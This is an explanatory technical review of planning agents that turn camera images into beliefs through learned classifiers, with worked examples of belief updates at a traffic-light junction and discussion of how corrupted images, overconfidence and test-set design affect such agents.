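# Planning agents with learned perception: how they behave on corrupted and unseen images, and how they are tested

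## Planning agents that see through a learned model

A planning agent is a program that chooses its actions by using a model of its world to predict their likely consequences. Chess programs work this way, and so do some robots and driving systems. A planner needs a description of the current situation, such as "the light is red, the road is clear", but a camera produces a grid of pixels. Many designers therefore use a trained neural network, the perception model, to turn each image into probabilities over possible situations, or into a list of numbers, called features, that a planner can compute with.

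The planner receives the network's output rather than the image itself. If rain or a dirty lens causes the network to misread an image, the planner will compute a sensible plan for the wrong situation.

### The car at the junction

*Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) describes a car approaching a junction. The car should cross only if the traffic light is green and no ambulance is coming. It uses a camera to see the light and an audio sensor to detect a siren. Neither is fully reliable, because snow can cover the light and street noise can be mistaken for a siren.

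The standard description of such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a decision problem in which the agent sees only observations, not the true state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave the classic account of it for artificial intelligence, drawing on older work in operations research. A POMDP has six main ingredients. In the version of the junction that Schäfers and colleagues simulated, they are these:

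- The *states* are full descriptions of the situation: the colour of the light (red, yellow or green), the car's place on a short road with six positions, and whether an ambulance is coming. That makes 36 states, plus those in which the car has reached the end of the road.
- The *actions* are to wait, or to move one or two positions along the road.
- The *transitions* are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and the action. A green light stays green with probability 0.6 and turns red with probability 0.4. If no ambulance is coming, one appears at the next step with probability 0.2.
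- The *rewards* are numbers that score what happens. Waiting costs 1 point, finishing the crossing on red costs 100, and finishing it with an ambulance coming costs a further 200. A clean crossing costs nothing.
- The *observations* are what the sensors deliver, together with the probability of each observation in each state. The car always has its exact position. The audio sensor never misses an ambulance, but when there is none it gives a false alarm half the time.
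- The *discount factor* is a number below 1, here 0.95, that makes later rewards count for less.

The return of an episode is its total discounted reward, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A car that waits three times and then crosses cleanly has a return of −1 − 0.95 − 0.90, or about −2.85. A car that never waits and runs a red light on its fourth step has a return of about −86. The planner looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest average return. With these numbers, a one-in-twenty chance of crossing on red lowers the average return about as much as five waits, which favors caution.

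Since the car cannot observe the state, it keeps a belief, which gives a probability for every state it might be in. Storing only the most likely state would discard the uncertainty the car needs to decide whether to look again. Suppose the belief puts green at 55 per cent and red at 45. A car that stores only "green" drives on and loses about 45 points on average, when it could have waited a step and taken another look, losing 1 point. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point with a robot lost in an office building. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of a floor but unsure whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh, and then reading a sign may be more useful than walking on. They also note that a properly computed belief holds everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state, so the agent doesn't need to store its old observations.

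### Why nobody can list the probabilities of images

To update its belief, the agent needs the probability of the latest observation in each state. For the audio sensor, these probabilities fit in a small table. Suppose the car's belief put the probability of a nearby ambulance at zero one step ago and puts it at 0.2 now. The sensor then reports a siren. It would always do so if an ambulance were near, but it would also do so half the time on an empty road, so the probability of an ambulance rises only to one third.

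The same calculation for the camera would need the probability of receiving this exact image if the light is red, if it is yellow, and if it is green. Schäfers and colleagues feed their traffic-light network images of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits, so no one can fill in a table of their probabilities. A formula would be hardly any easier to write, because it would have to cover every angle of the sun and every smear on the lens.

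Most methods for handling large observation spaces work poorly on images. Sorting images into a manageable number of bins is hard to do without losing the detail that matters. Other planners, such as POMCP (2010), represent the belief as a set of guessed states, simulate an observation for each, and keep the guesses whose simulated observation matches the real one. This works when the observation is "siren" or "no siren", but two photographs of the same red light almost never match pixel for pixel, so the planner would discard good guesses along with bad ones.

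An image classifier can estimate how probable each of the three light colours is, given the image. Bayes' rule then converts these probabilities into a form the belief update can use, so the agent doesn't have to estimate directly how probable the image is given a colour, which isn't workable. Training the classifier requires only labelled photographs, and Schäfers and colleagues could use an existing public collection of traffic lights. The classifier handles only the light, and the audio sensor keeps its small table.

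The drawback is that learned probabilities replace hand-written ones. Schäfers and colleagues prove that if the classifier's probabilities were exact, the belief would be the same as with full knowledge of the camera. Real classifiers are not exact. Their confidence depends on the images they were trained on, and a foggy junction may look like none of them.

### The designs

The method of Schäfers and colleagues is the clearest example of a classifier feeding a belief-based planner. It forms a belief by combining the classifier's probabilities with data from the other sensors and the agent's past observations and actions, and the planner uses that belief to choose an action. When one image is bad, the other information can still keep the belief from changing much.

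Other agents search inside a learned world model. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) define such a model as an encoder that compresses an image into a short internal summary, joined to a predictor that computes how the summary will change after an action. The planner tries many action sequences in this model, executes the first step or steps of the sequence that the model predicts will end nearest the goal, and then plans again from a fresh image.

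Raychaudhuri and Chang (2025), in *Semantic Mapping in Indoor Embodied AI*, compare two kinds of agents that navigate buildings. Modular agents have separate parts that recognise objects, draw a map and plan a path, while end-to-end agents use a single trained network to turn camera images into movements. End-to-end agents are usually not planning agents in the sense used here, but comparing them with modular agents shows the trade-offs of using separate parts, which are easier to inspect and reuse but can pass errors on to later parts. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) still uses the same distinction.

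### Corrupted images, new images, new scenes and attacks

People use "unfamiliar image" for at least four different things, and results about one of them say little about the others.

A classifier trained on photographs of one town's traffic lights receives a corrupted image when fog washes out the colour of a red light. The light itself is still red. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines common corruptions as changes to the appearance of an image that leave its semantic content alone. That definition fits severe corruptions less well, since snow on the lens can remove the content altogether. For a planning agent, it is safer to define a corruption as a change to the image that leaves the true state of the world unchanged. The best action can still change, because it is wise for a car to wait when it cannot see the light.

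Suppose that on a clear day the camera photographs a red light that is not in the training photographs, but is in the same town and of the same make as the lights that are. The image is new, but it is uncorrupted and of a known kind, so a useful classifier must handle it. Researchers test this with images held out from training, and a classifier that fails the test has mostly memorised its examples.

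If the car moves to a country where the lamps sit side by side and sometimes flash, this new kind of scene can break more than the perception model. The planner's list of states includes only three colours, so a classifier trained on those three classes could not report a flashing light, however good it was. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) tests a physical version of the problem with agents that push objects. An object with a different shape responds differently to a push, so the planner's predictions can be wrong even when the camera view is perfect. In fog, by contrast, the planner's model of the junction is still correct and only its input is bad.

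Experiments often combine visual corruption with a change of environment. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) trains navigation agents in one set of simulated apartments and tests them in another with corrupted camera images. A low score could come from the new rooms or from the corrupted images, and telling which requires also running the same agent in the new rooms with a clean camera. The two kinds of change can also be hard to distinguish, since a badly set exposure and nightfall could both darken an image and produce much the same pixels. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) makes a reasonable choice by counting a shift in the hue of the image as a visual corruption and a change in the colour of an object as a change to the environment.

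The remaining case is an attack, in which somebody alters the image on purpose so as to cause the worst outcome, for instance by changing a few pixels until the classifier takes red for green. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into two formulas. Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. Robustness to corruption is an average over a set $C$ of corruptions $c$, such as blur and fog:

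$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

Robustness to attack is a minimum over every small change $\delta$ to the image, up to some size $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

A classifier can do well on average on images corrupted by fog and blur but badly on the worst possible pattern of pixels, because testing the average doesn't involve searching for that pattern. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but the experiments on corruption don't include an attacker.

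### From Visual Tree Search to the studies of 2026

Planners could handle beliefs well long before they could handle images. *Compositional Learning-based Planning for Vision POMDPs* (Deglurkar, Lim and colleagues, 2023) combined the two abilities in a system called Visual Tree Search. One network scores how well an image fits a guessed state, another proposes states that would fit the image, and a third generates images that the agent might see next. A tree search uses these networks to look several steps ahead, branching over possible actions and observations. In one task, the training images from a dark stretch of corridor carried salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels). For one test, the researchers replaced this noise with black squares, which they had not used in training. The change was modest, but later tests follow the same pattern of training on one sort of image and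 then damaging the images in some other way.

In 2021, *RobustNav* tested navigation agents on seven kinds of image corruption. It also disrupted the agents' movements, for example by making them drift to one side, which is a different problem from bad vision.

Later systems used large pretrained networks for some of their perception. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) uses such models to estimate what a robot cannot be sure of, and plans over the resulting beliefs. However, its simplified planning model assumes that each observation is exactly correct, and corrupted images violate this assumption.

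Several studies took up the problem in 2026. Schäfers and colleagues replaced the image generator with a classifier and corrupted a chosen share of the images. Theirs is the most direct study of the subject, because one can inspect the agent's belief and trace a wrong reading from the classifier to the belief to the action. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, ran seven navigation agents in unfamiliar buildings with damaged colour images and, for the agents that use them, damaged depth images, which record distances. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) swapped the image encoder while keeping the design of the predictor and the planner fixed, so that differences in performance on damaged images could be attributed to the encoder. *Adapt for Planning*, the newest of these studies, appeared in October and tested three world models on seven visual corruptions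 and on changes to the objects themselves, while letting the models keep learning during the test.

Scores from different studies can't be compared directly. *NavTrust* measures how often an agent arrives and how direct its path was, while Schäfers and colleagues report returns, and "noise" in one study may be far harsher than "noise" in another. The first question is therefore how agents behave when their images are corrupted, including whether they slow down, wander, or drive confidently through a red light. The answer depends on how researchers build the tests, from the images and corruptions they choose to the agents they use for comparison. The remaining question is what the results show, especially whether an agent that withstands noise and blur will also manage in a place it has never seen.

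## How a misread image leads to a bad decision

Suppose a car's camera produces a damaged picture of a red light and the classifier reads it as green. Whether the car drives on depends on the classifier's confidence, the car's belief before the image arrived, and the readings from its other sensors. The belief update combines these into a probability for each state. Schäfers and colleagues use the classifier's output to replace one factor in the standard update.

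### The belief update, step by step

The car begins with a prediction. It takes its old belief $b$ and the action $a$ it has just chosen, and works out how probable each next state $s'$ is before it looks at anything:

$$\Pr(s'\mid b,a)=\sum_{s} b(s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)$$

Here $T$ stands for the transition probabilities. If the car's belief assigns probability 1 to green and the car waits one step, its predicted belief is 0.6 green and 0.4 red, because a green light turns red with probability 0.4.

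Then an observation $z$ arrives. The car multiplies the predicted probability of each state by $O(z\mid s')$, the probability of receiving that observation in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(z\mid s')\,\Pr(s'\mid b,a)}{\sum_{s''}O(z\mid s'')\,\Pr(s''\mid b,a)}$$

This is the standard update. To bring in the classifier, Schäfers and colleagues separate the image $z_v$ from the rest of the observation $z_n$, and pick out the visual part of the state, $s_v$, which at the junction is the colour of the light. They assume that

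$$O(z\mid s)=O_v(z_v\mid s_v)\cdot O_n(z_n\mid s)$$

The assumptions are that the image depends only on the visual part of the state and that, given the state, the image and the other sensor readings are independent. The first assumption isn't strictly true even at the junction, because a traffic light looks larger from close up, so a photograph of it also carries information about the car's position. According to the paper, an agent can ignore such information and still have a valid policy, though perhaps not the best one. A snowstorm that covers the light and muffles the siren would be a worse violation, because the update would treat two failures with the same cause as unrelated.

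The factor $O_n$ is the small table for the audio sensor. The factor $O_v$ is unknown, and Bayes' rule turns it around:

$$O_v(z_v\mid s_v)=\frac{\Pr(s_v\mid z_v)\,\Pr(z_v)}{\Pr(s_v)}$$

The classifier's output, $f(s_v\mid z_v)$, approximates the probability of each colour given the image. Nobody can calculate $\Pr(z_v)$, the overall probability of this exact image, but it is the same number for every state. It therefore appears in the numerator of the update and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. That leaves $\Pr(s_v)$, the probability of each colour before anyone has looked. Schäfers and colleagues set it to one third for each colour, so it cancels as well. What remains is

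$$b'(s')\;\propto\; f(s'_v\mid z_v)\cdot O_n(z_n\mid s')\cdot \Pr(s'\mid b,a)$$

The new belief is proportional to the classifier's probability, times the likelihood of the non-image observation, times the predicted belief.

The substitution above proves the paper's theorem that an exact classifier recovers the standard update. The theorem requires $f(s_v\mid z_v)=\Pr(s_v\mid z_v)$ for every image. An exact classifier can sometimes name the wrong colour, but its probabilities must be correct. If snow hides the lamps completely, for example, it should return one third for each colour. The probabilities must also refer to a collection of images in which the three colours are equally common, because otherwise $\Pr(s_v)$ would not cancel.

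The theorem doesn't limit how wrong the belief can become when the classifier is slightly wrong, and the error can be large. If the classifier gives red a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, it is off by less than one percentage point, but the belief's odds on red become about ten times too low.

Schäfers and colleagues also derive the formula without assuming a uniform prior, by treating the predicted belief and the classifier's output as two estimates and multiplying their probabilities. Multiplying makes sense when the estimates rely on different information. If both contain the same mistake for the same reason, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

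### One damaged image, two readings

Suppose the predicted belief about the light is red 0.7, green 0.2 and yellow 0.1, and the light is actually red. The audio sensor never misses an ambulance and is silent, so the car can rule one out. The table shows how two possible misreadings of the damaged image would each change the belief.

| Colour | Predicted belief | Confident reading | Belief after it | Hesitant reading | Belief after it |
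|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Green | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Yellow | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

For the confident reading, the products are 0.007 for red, 0.196 for green and 0.001 for yellow. Dividing the green product by their sum, 0.204, gives about 0.96 for green. For the hesitant reading, the products are 0.21, 0.10 and 0.02, and the same calculation gives about 0.64 for red.

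Both readings rank green first, but only the confident one overturns the car's belief in red. The car's prior odds were 7 to 2 in favour of red, so green becomes more likely than red only if the classifier's probability for green is more than 3.5 times its probability for red. That ratio is 5 to 3 in the hesitant reading and 98 to 1 in the confident one.

The planner compares the expected loss of each action. Suppose the light's current colour decides the score, and crossing on red loses 100 points. Before the image arrived, driving on had an expected loss of 70 points. After the hesitant reading, the expected loss is still 64, and waiting one step loses only 1, so the car waits. After the confident reading, it is about 3.4, roughly the loss from waiting a few steps, so driving on becomes a reasonable gamble. The light is in fact red, so a car that drives on loses 100 points, even though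 its planner worked correctly from the false belief it was given.

A later image can correct the car's belief if the car is still waiting. If the light has stayed red, a correct reading that favours red by 98 to 1 brings the odds back exactly to where they started. But one very confident error can outweigh several hesitant correct readings. If each favoured red by only 5 to 3, the car would need seven of them before red was again the more likely colour.

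### Confidence that the image does not justify

The update fails most directly when the classifier is overconfident. Schäfers and colleagues found that their traffic-light classifier was often overconfident on noisy images. Their agents can discount a reading that looks uncertain, but they have no reason to discount a wrong reading with a confidence of 0.98.

The classifiers had also been calibrated with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a fitted number $T$ before converting them into probabilities. Values above 1 make the probabilities more even, and values below 1 make them more extreme. For the classifier in another task, an icy grid called FrozenLake, the best value was 1.222, which would reduce odds of 98 to 1 to about 43 to 1. For the traffic lights it was 0.961, which would raise the same odds to about 118 to 1. The experiments put corrupted images only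 in the planning and test sets, so the calibration presumably used clean images. The traffic-light classifier was slightly underconfident on clean images, and correcting this made it slightly more confident on noisy ones too.

### The same mistake counted many times

Even a modest error can grow if it repeats. Suppose a door stays either open or shut, and an agent starts with even odds between the two. A smear on the lens makes the classifier give the wrong state a probability of 0.6, so the update multiplies the odds of that state by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each time the agent looks through the same smear and gets the same reading, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 again. After five looks the odds are $1.5^5$, or about 7.6 to 1, and the belief in the wrong state is 0.88. After ten it is 0.98.

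The agent can become overconfident even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated on single images. Suppose that readings of 0.6 are right 60 per cent of the time, and that whatever causes an error stays in place from one image to the next. Five identical readings are then still right only 60 per cent of the time, but the agent treats them as independent and becomes 88 per cent confident. A test can expose this problem by keeping the same smear in place across images, but will miss it if it draws new damage for each one.

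Wrong readings build up less when the world can change, because each prediction step moves the belief back towards 0.5. If the state switches with probability 0.2 at each step, the same five wrong readings raise the belief only to 0.71, and more of them can't raise it past about 0.72. The effect of correct readings fades at the same rate, so they can't make the agent very certain either.

Combining several looks is very useful when each one brings new information. Ponce, Dayton and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation for Graph-Based Learning in Dynamic Data-Driven Applications Systems*, use nearly the same update to classify a picture from partial views. Their program repeatedly examines a randomly chosen patch and updates its belief, stopping when one class reaches a probability of 0.99 or after 50 patches. On a standard set of small photographs, it reached 90.1 per cent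 accuracy with about 27 patches per picture, against 77.2 per cent for the best earlier network. They didn't compare it with an earlier network that was allowed as many looks, so some of the gain may come from looking more often rather than from the Bayesian rule. They also acknowledge that overlapping patches make the belief too confident, because part of each new patch has already been counted.

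Roboticists ran into this well before the current planners. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, worked with a robot that searches a building for doors and signs. If the robot stands still in front of an unchanging scene, they argued, it should learn almost nothing after the first handful of images. In the simpler of their two corrections, the new belief is a weighted average:

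$$b_{\text{new}}=\alpha\, b_{\text{indep}}+(1-\alpha)\, b_{\text{old}}$$

Here $b_{\text{indep}}$ is the belief that a fully independent observation would produce. The weight $\alpha$ is 0 if the robot looks again from the same spot and rises to 1 at a distance of three metres. With the smeared lens, a second look from the same spot would leave the belief at 0.6. However, the correction relies on distance, and moving three metres helps with a reflection on a glass door but not with a smear on the lens, which moves with the camera.

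Velez and colleagues used a more flexible version of the correction in a simulated search for two signs among two decoys. Of the signs their planner reported, 93 per cent were real, and it found 72 per cent of the real ones. For a planner that assumed independent observations, the figures were 54 and 43 per cent. That planner also travelled less, 23 metres against 34, because its confidence rose too early and it stopped searching. There were only 20 trials, and the planners differed in how they searched for paths as well as in how they counted evidence, so the whole gap can't be attributed to correlation. In a simpler scene with one sign, the difference was small.

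### Unequal classes and impossible readings

The uniform prior causes trouble if the training set contains more pictures of one colour than another. If the set has two green lights for every red one, a classifier that has learned it perfectly will return green 2/3 and red 1/3 for a test image so foggy that it shows nothing. Those are the right probabilities for a random picture from that set, but the update treats them as evidence from the image and doubles the odds on green. If the light stays the same and the car starts with even odds, five such images raise the odds to 32 to 1, or a belief in green of 0.97, although none of them contains any information about the light.

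The fix is to divide the classifier's probabilities by the class frequencies in training before using them. *Classification with a Network of Partially Informative Agents* (2024) describes this kind of adjustment for prior class probabilities, which agents apply repeatedly as they update their beliefs. The adjustment takes little computation, but it works only if the probabilities are otherwise sound. It does not correct a classifier that assigns a high probability to green when shown fog.

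The update can also fail completely. A yellow light in the simulated junction always turns green, so a car that is certain of yellow will next predict green with probability 1. If the classifier then gives red a probability of 1 and green exactly 0, the product of the predicted and classifier probabilities is zero for every state, and the products can't be rescaled to sum to 1. (In exact arithmetic, this type of classifier never returns zero, but computer rounding can produce one.) Schäfers and colleagues reset the belief to a uniform distribution over all states when this happens.

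This reset discards the car's beliefs about the ambulance and its own position as well as the light. At the junction, it at least leads to caution, since a car that assigns a probability of one third to a red light and one half to an ambulance has good reason to wait. The same reset could do harm in a task where standing still is dangerous. Ponce and colleagues avoid empty beliefs by adding a small constant to both factors before multiplying them. In the yellow-light example, their rule would split the belief almost evenly between green and red and leave yellow close to zero, which seems more sensible when the prediction and the reading contradict each other.

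Neither method addresses near-contradictions. Suppose there are only two colours, the car predicts green with probability 0.99, and the classifier returns red with probability 0.999. The update favours the more extreme probability, giving red 0.91, and continues as normal. The rescaling hides how unlikely the classifier's output was under the car's prediction.

### Planners that commit to one reading

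Many planners keep only the most likely reading of an image. If such a planner misread a red light at a junction as green, it would drive through whether the reading was confident or uncertain.

An intermediate design keeps the classifier's probabilities but ignores earlier readings. Schäfers and colleagues include one such agent, PSRL-HSVI, in their comparisons. After the hesitant reading, it would give red a probability of 0.3, which makes the expected loss from driving on 30 points, so it would wait. Memory starts to matter when the classifier is more confident in its error. With a reading of green 0.9, red 0.05 and yellow 0.05, the expected loss from driving on is 5 points for the agent without memory and 16 for the agent with the full update, which still gives red a probability of 0.16. When the reading for green is 0.98, neither agent has much protection.

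Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, describe how commitment fails in a household robot that uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to establish the facts. In one task, the robot has to put a book on a shelf. A radio is behind the robot's gripper, and the model wrongly reports that the gripper is holding the book. The planner sends the robot to the shelf without the book, and the robot discovers the mistake only when it gets there, then plans again. In another task, a bowl is out of sight in a cabinet. The planner keeps sending the robot to the bowl, and the robot never finishes the task.

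Azran and colleagues instead ask the model whether each fact is true, false or impossible to tell, and use the probabilities of the answers to update a belief about the state. "Impossible to tell" leaves the belief unchanged. The planner then collects the most likely states until their total probability passes a threshold, and looks for a plan that works in all of them. If the book is in the gripper with probability 0.8 and the threshold is 0.9, the plan has to work whether or not the book is there. They report more completed tasks than with a planner that commits to one reading. But if the model had wrongly given a probability of 0.98 that the book was in the gripper, the planner would have considered only states where it was, and the robot would have gone to the shelf as before. The planner in *Seeing is Believing* can fail in a similar way, because it updates only the facts that its vision-language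 model is confident about, and the model can be confident and wrong.

A planner can also use the task to check its reading of an image. Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning*, tried this on Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a program restacks blocks from a starting arrangement into a goal arrangement. Their network takes a picture of each arrangement and gives, for every block, a probability for each thing it might be resting on. The planner searches for moves by gradually adjusting numbers to reduce a penalty for missing the goal, making needless moves and passing through arrangements that break the rules, such as two blocks resting directly on the same block. One version of the planner can adjust only the moves, while the other can also adjust the perception network, with a further penalty for straying far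 from its original reading.

Wei and AbdAlmageed blurred the start and goal pictures of 100 problems without retraining the network on blurred images. The planner produced 59 valid plans when its perception was frozen and 83 when it could revise what it perceived. Both versions solved all 100 problems from clear pictures, so the blur accounts for the failures. The revisions increased the time per problem from 10.1 to 13.3 seconds.

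A gap of 24 problems in 100 is too large to be luck, but the experiment doesn't measure how much harm comes from committing to a single reading, because the frozen version also keeps its probabilities and just can't change them. One risk of the method is that the planner can lower its penalty by revising its reading of the image until the goal looks easy to reach, even if the new reading is wrong. The penalty for straying from the first reading is meant to limit this. Blocksworld's strict rules also help, because they rule out many misreadings. But at a junction, a red light and a green light are both possible, so no such rule would expose a misread light.

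### Injecting errors directly

Damaging an image changes the classifier's output in ways that are hard to control, but an experimenter can alter the output directly instead. *PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with household tasks in simulated apartments, where the language model GPT-5.2 chose actions based on a list of visible objects. In the reference condition, the simulator supplied a perfect list. In other conditions, the researchers randomly deleted a share of the objects from the list or had a vision-language model identify the objects from the camera image.

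| What the planner received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Perfect list of visible objects | 74.0% |
| 20% of objects dropped | 72.0% |
| 40% of objects dropped | 64.0% |
| Objects named by a vision-language model | 62.0% |

Random omissions did little damage at first. An agent that misses an object can often detect it later, when it comes closer. The agent did slightly worse with the vision-language model than with 40 per cent of objects removed at random, even though the simulator helped by matching each type of object the model named to the real items in view. Lim and colleagues attribute this to systematic errors. The model tended to miss the objects that the task depended on, such as a refrigerator when the agent had to fill a container. If each object has an independent 40 per cent chance of being missed on each look, the agent will miss the refrigerator three times in a row only about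 6 per cent of the time. A model that doesn't recognise that refrigerator may miss it on every look.

The explanation is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. The comparison used only 45 tasks, so one task accounts for 2.2 percentage points, about the whole difference between the last two rows of the table. The percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 45. The agent's extra effort is perhaps better evidence. With the vision-language model's lists, it took an average of 34.0 steps instead of 26.6 and used nearly twice as much text, which is consistent with searching for things it had failed to recognise.

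### Errors that leave the action unchanged

Some misreadings do no harm because the agent still chooses the right action. Suppose the car's classifier again gives a red light a 0.98 probability of being green, but the audio sensor also detects a siren, which puts the probability of an ambulance at one third, as in the earlier example. Driving on then has an expected loss of about 67 points from the ambulance alone, so the car waits whatever the camera shows.

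*Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022) builds a training method on this observation. Engineers often make a vision network more robust by adding randomly cropped, blurred or brightened images to its training set. The paper argues that many of these changes are "ultimately benign for control": they may shift the network's output a little but barely affect the control cost of the robot's movements. Its method instead searches for realistic changes to a scene that raise that cost. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the method learned to blur the centre line, which the aircraft steers by. On night-time images, retraining with these changes gave a control cost 36 per cent lower than retraining with random ones. However, the program that generated the images had already been trained on night scenes, which gave the method an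 advantage.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured the same effect for errors in a planner's predictions rather than in its images. Their agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid described by twelve numbers. Six of these are relevant to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and the other six are irrelevant, such as the position of a wandering distractor. The researchers built two models whose total errors differed by only 1 per cent. The agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the model whose errors were mostly in the irrelevant numbers, and 37 per cent of the time with the model whose errors were mostly in the relevant ones. Errors in the relevant numbers harmed performance only when they were large enough to put the agent or the key in the wrong square.

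Which errors matter also depends on the task. One of the irrelevant numbers represented a colour, and a model could get it wrong without doing worse at the task. When Wang and colleagues changed the task so that the colour showed which of two goals was safe, the ranking of the models reversed.

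## Dividing images between training, planning and testing

A planner with an estimate of how often its classifier misreads images can allow for the mistakes, for instance by having the agent look twice at a traffic light or take a route without one. But a classifier makes far fewer mistakes on its training images than on new ones, so the estimate depends on which images the planner uses. Schäfers and colleagues therefore divide the images for each task into three sets. Perception images train the classifier. Planning images stand in for whatever the agent may later see while the planner is computing a policy. Test images are used only when the agent carries out the finished policy.

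### What the planner expects to see

To compare actions, the planner has to simulate the images that might arrive after each one. It draws them from the planning set $D^{\text{plan}}$, in which every image $z_v$ comes with a label $s_v$, such as "red". The estimated probability of an image, given the visual part of the state, is a simple proportion:

$$\hat O_v(z_v\mid s_v)=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(z_v,s_v)\text{ in }D^{\text{plan}}}{\text{number of pairs in }D^{\text{plan}}\text{ with label }s_v}$$

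If the set holds 100 different pictures of red lights, each has probability 0.01 when the light is red, and every image outside the set has probability zero.

Schäfers and colleagues use these proportions only to draw an image, and then update the simulated belief with the classifier's probabilities for that image, just as the real agent will. If the classifier misreads four of the 100 red lights, the simulated car misreads a red light 4 per cent of the time. Using the proportions to update the belief as well would remove these errors from the simulation. Each picture has only one label, so a picture of a red light has probability zero if the light is green, and the belief in red would jump to 1 as soon as that picture is drawn. The planner would then prepare a policy for a car that never misreads a light.

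This works only if the classifier has not trained on the planning images. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained eight networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and eight on MNIST-1D, a set of simple signals modelled on handwritten digits. When they trained the networks on the same examples they used for scoring, every network reached 100 per cent. On held-out examples, the same designs scored 92 to 95 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 54 to 65 per cent on MNIST-1D.

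Suppose a planner expected the classifier to make no mistakes at the junction, where the light is red half the time. The car waits if it reads red, for a penalty of 3 points, and drives on if it reads green. A detour with no light has a penalty of 4 points. With no misreadings, the junction's average penalty is 1.5 points, so the planner chooses it. But if the classifier misreads one image in ten, the car will run a red light on 5 per cent of trips, which adds an average of 5 points per trip. It will still wait half the time, so the junction's average penalty is 6.5 points and the detour would have been better.

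Held-out planning images correct the planner's forecast of future readings, but they don't change how the agent treats a reading it has already received. The belief update still uses the classifier's own probabilities, so a confident misreading does as much damage as before. The forecast is also rough if the planning set is small. If a classifier misreads 5 per cent of red lights, a set of 20 red lights has a 36 per cent chance of containing none that it misreads, and the planner would then forecast no errors on red lights.

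DQN, one of the agents compared, is an end-to-end network that learns by trial and error to estimate each action's return directly from images. It has no separate classifier, so Schäfers and colleagues train it on the perception and planning images together. It therefore learns from the same images as the other agents, and the test images are held out for all of them.

### The three image sources

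The images come from a game renderer and two public collections of photographs.

| Task | Images | Division | What is new in a test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 384 renderings of a 4-by-4 map; 1,536 of an 8-by-8 map | 50% training, 10% validation, 40% test | At most, another rendering of a known position |
| FlowerGrid | Photographs of 25 flower species | The collection's original split | Another photograph of a known species |
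| Intersection | 1,484 photographs of traffic lights | The collection's train–test split, with a fifth of the training part used for validation | Another photograph of a known colour |

In FrozenLake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole in the ice. Schäfers and colleagues rendered an image for every combination of state and action, which comes to 24 per cell on both maps. The agent uses the image to find its position.

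FlowerGrid is a 5-by-5 grid in which each cell stands for one species. The agent sees a photograph of the species in its cell, and must pick a target flower and then reach the far corner. The photographs come from the 102 Category Flower Dataset, whose original split has ten photographs of each species for training, ten for validation and the rest for testing.

The traffic lights come from a small public project, and all the photographs come from a self-driving car course at MIT. A catalogue entry for the project, Ecosyste.ms' *traffic-light-classifier*, lists 904 red lights, 536 green and only 44 yellow. It also lists an accuracy of 99.66 per cent on the test images for the project's hand-built classifier. One error in 297 images, a fifth of the collection, would produce that score. If the test set is that fifth and the split kept the colours in proportion, it has only about nine yellow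 lights.

The belief update does not correct for this imbalance. If the classifier has learned these proportions, it will rate red as 1.7 times as likely as green, and about 20 times as likely as yellow, when an image is uninformative. An error towards red at least makes the car more cautious at the junction.

Schäfers and colleagues describe these divisions as training, validation and test sets, but do not state which one supplied the planning images. The validation images are the obvious candidates, but they would provide only two or three pictures per cell for FrozenLake. The researchers also stopped training the FrozenLake classifier when its accuracy on the validation images stopped improving, so planning with those images would make the planner's forecast slightly too optimistic. Taking the planning images from the published test portion would avoid both problems, provided the final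 evaluation used the rest of that portion. In either case, the researchers report that they evaluated each policy on images not used in its training.

### How new a test image is

Another rendering of a familiar scene is hardly new. Another photograph of a known class is a bigger change, because two pictures of the same species can differ in the plant, angle, light and background. Of the three tasks, FlowerGrid tests this best, and its classifier is the least accurate. A new place is a bigger change again, since the background, lighting and make of the objects can all change together. The biggest change is a class missing from training.

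FlowerGrid is unrealistic in a way that helps a belief-based planner. At every step, the simulator picks a random photograph of the right species, so an agent that stays in one cell sees a different plant each time, whereas a real robot standing in front of a flower would keep seeing the same one. Successive images in the simulator are therefore nearly independent, as the belief update assumes.

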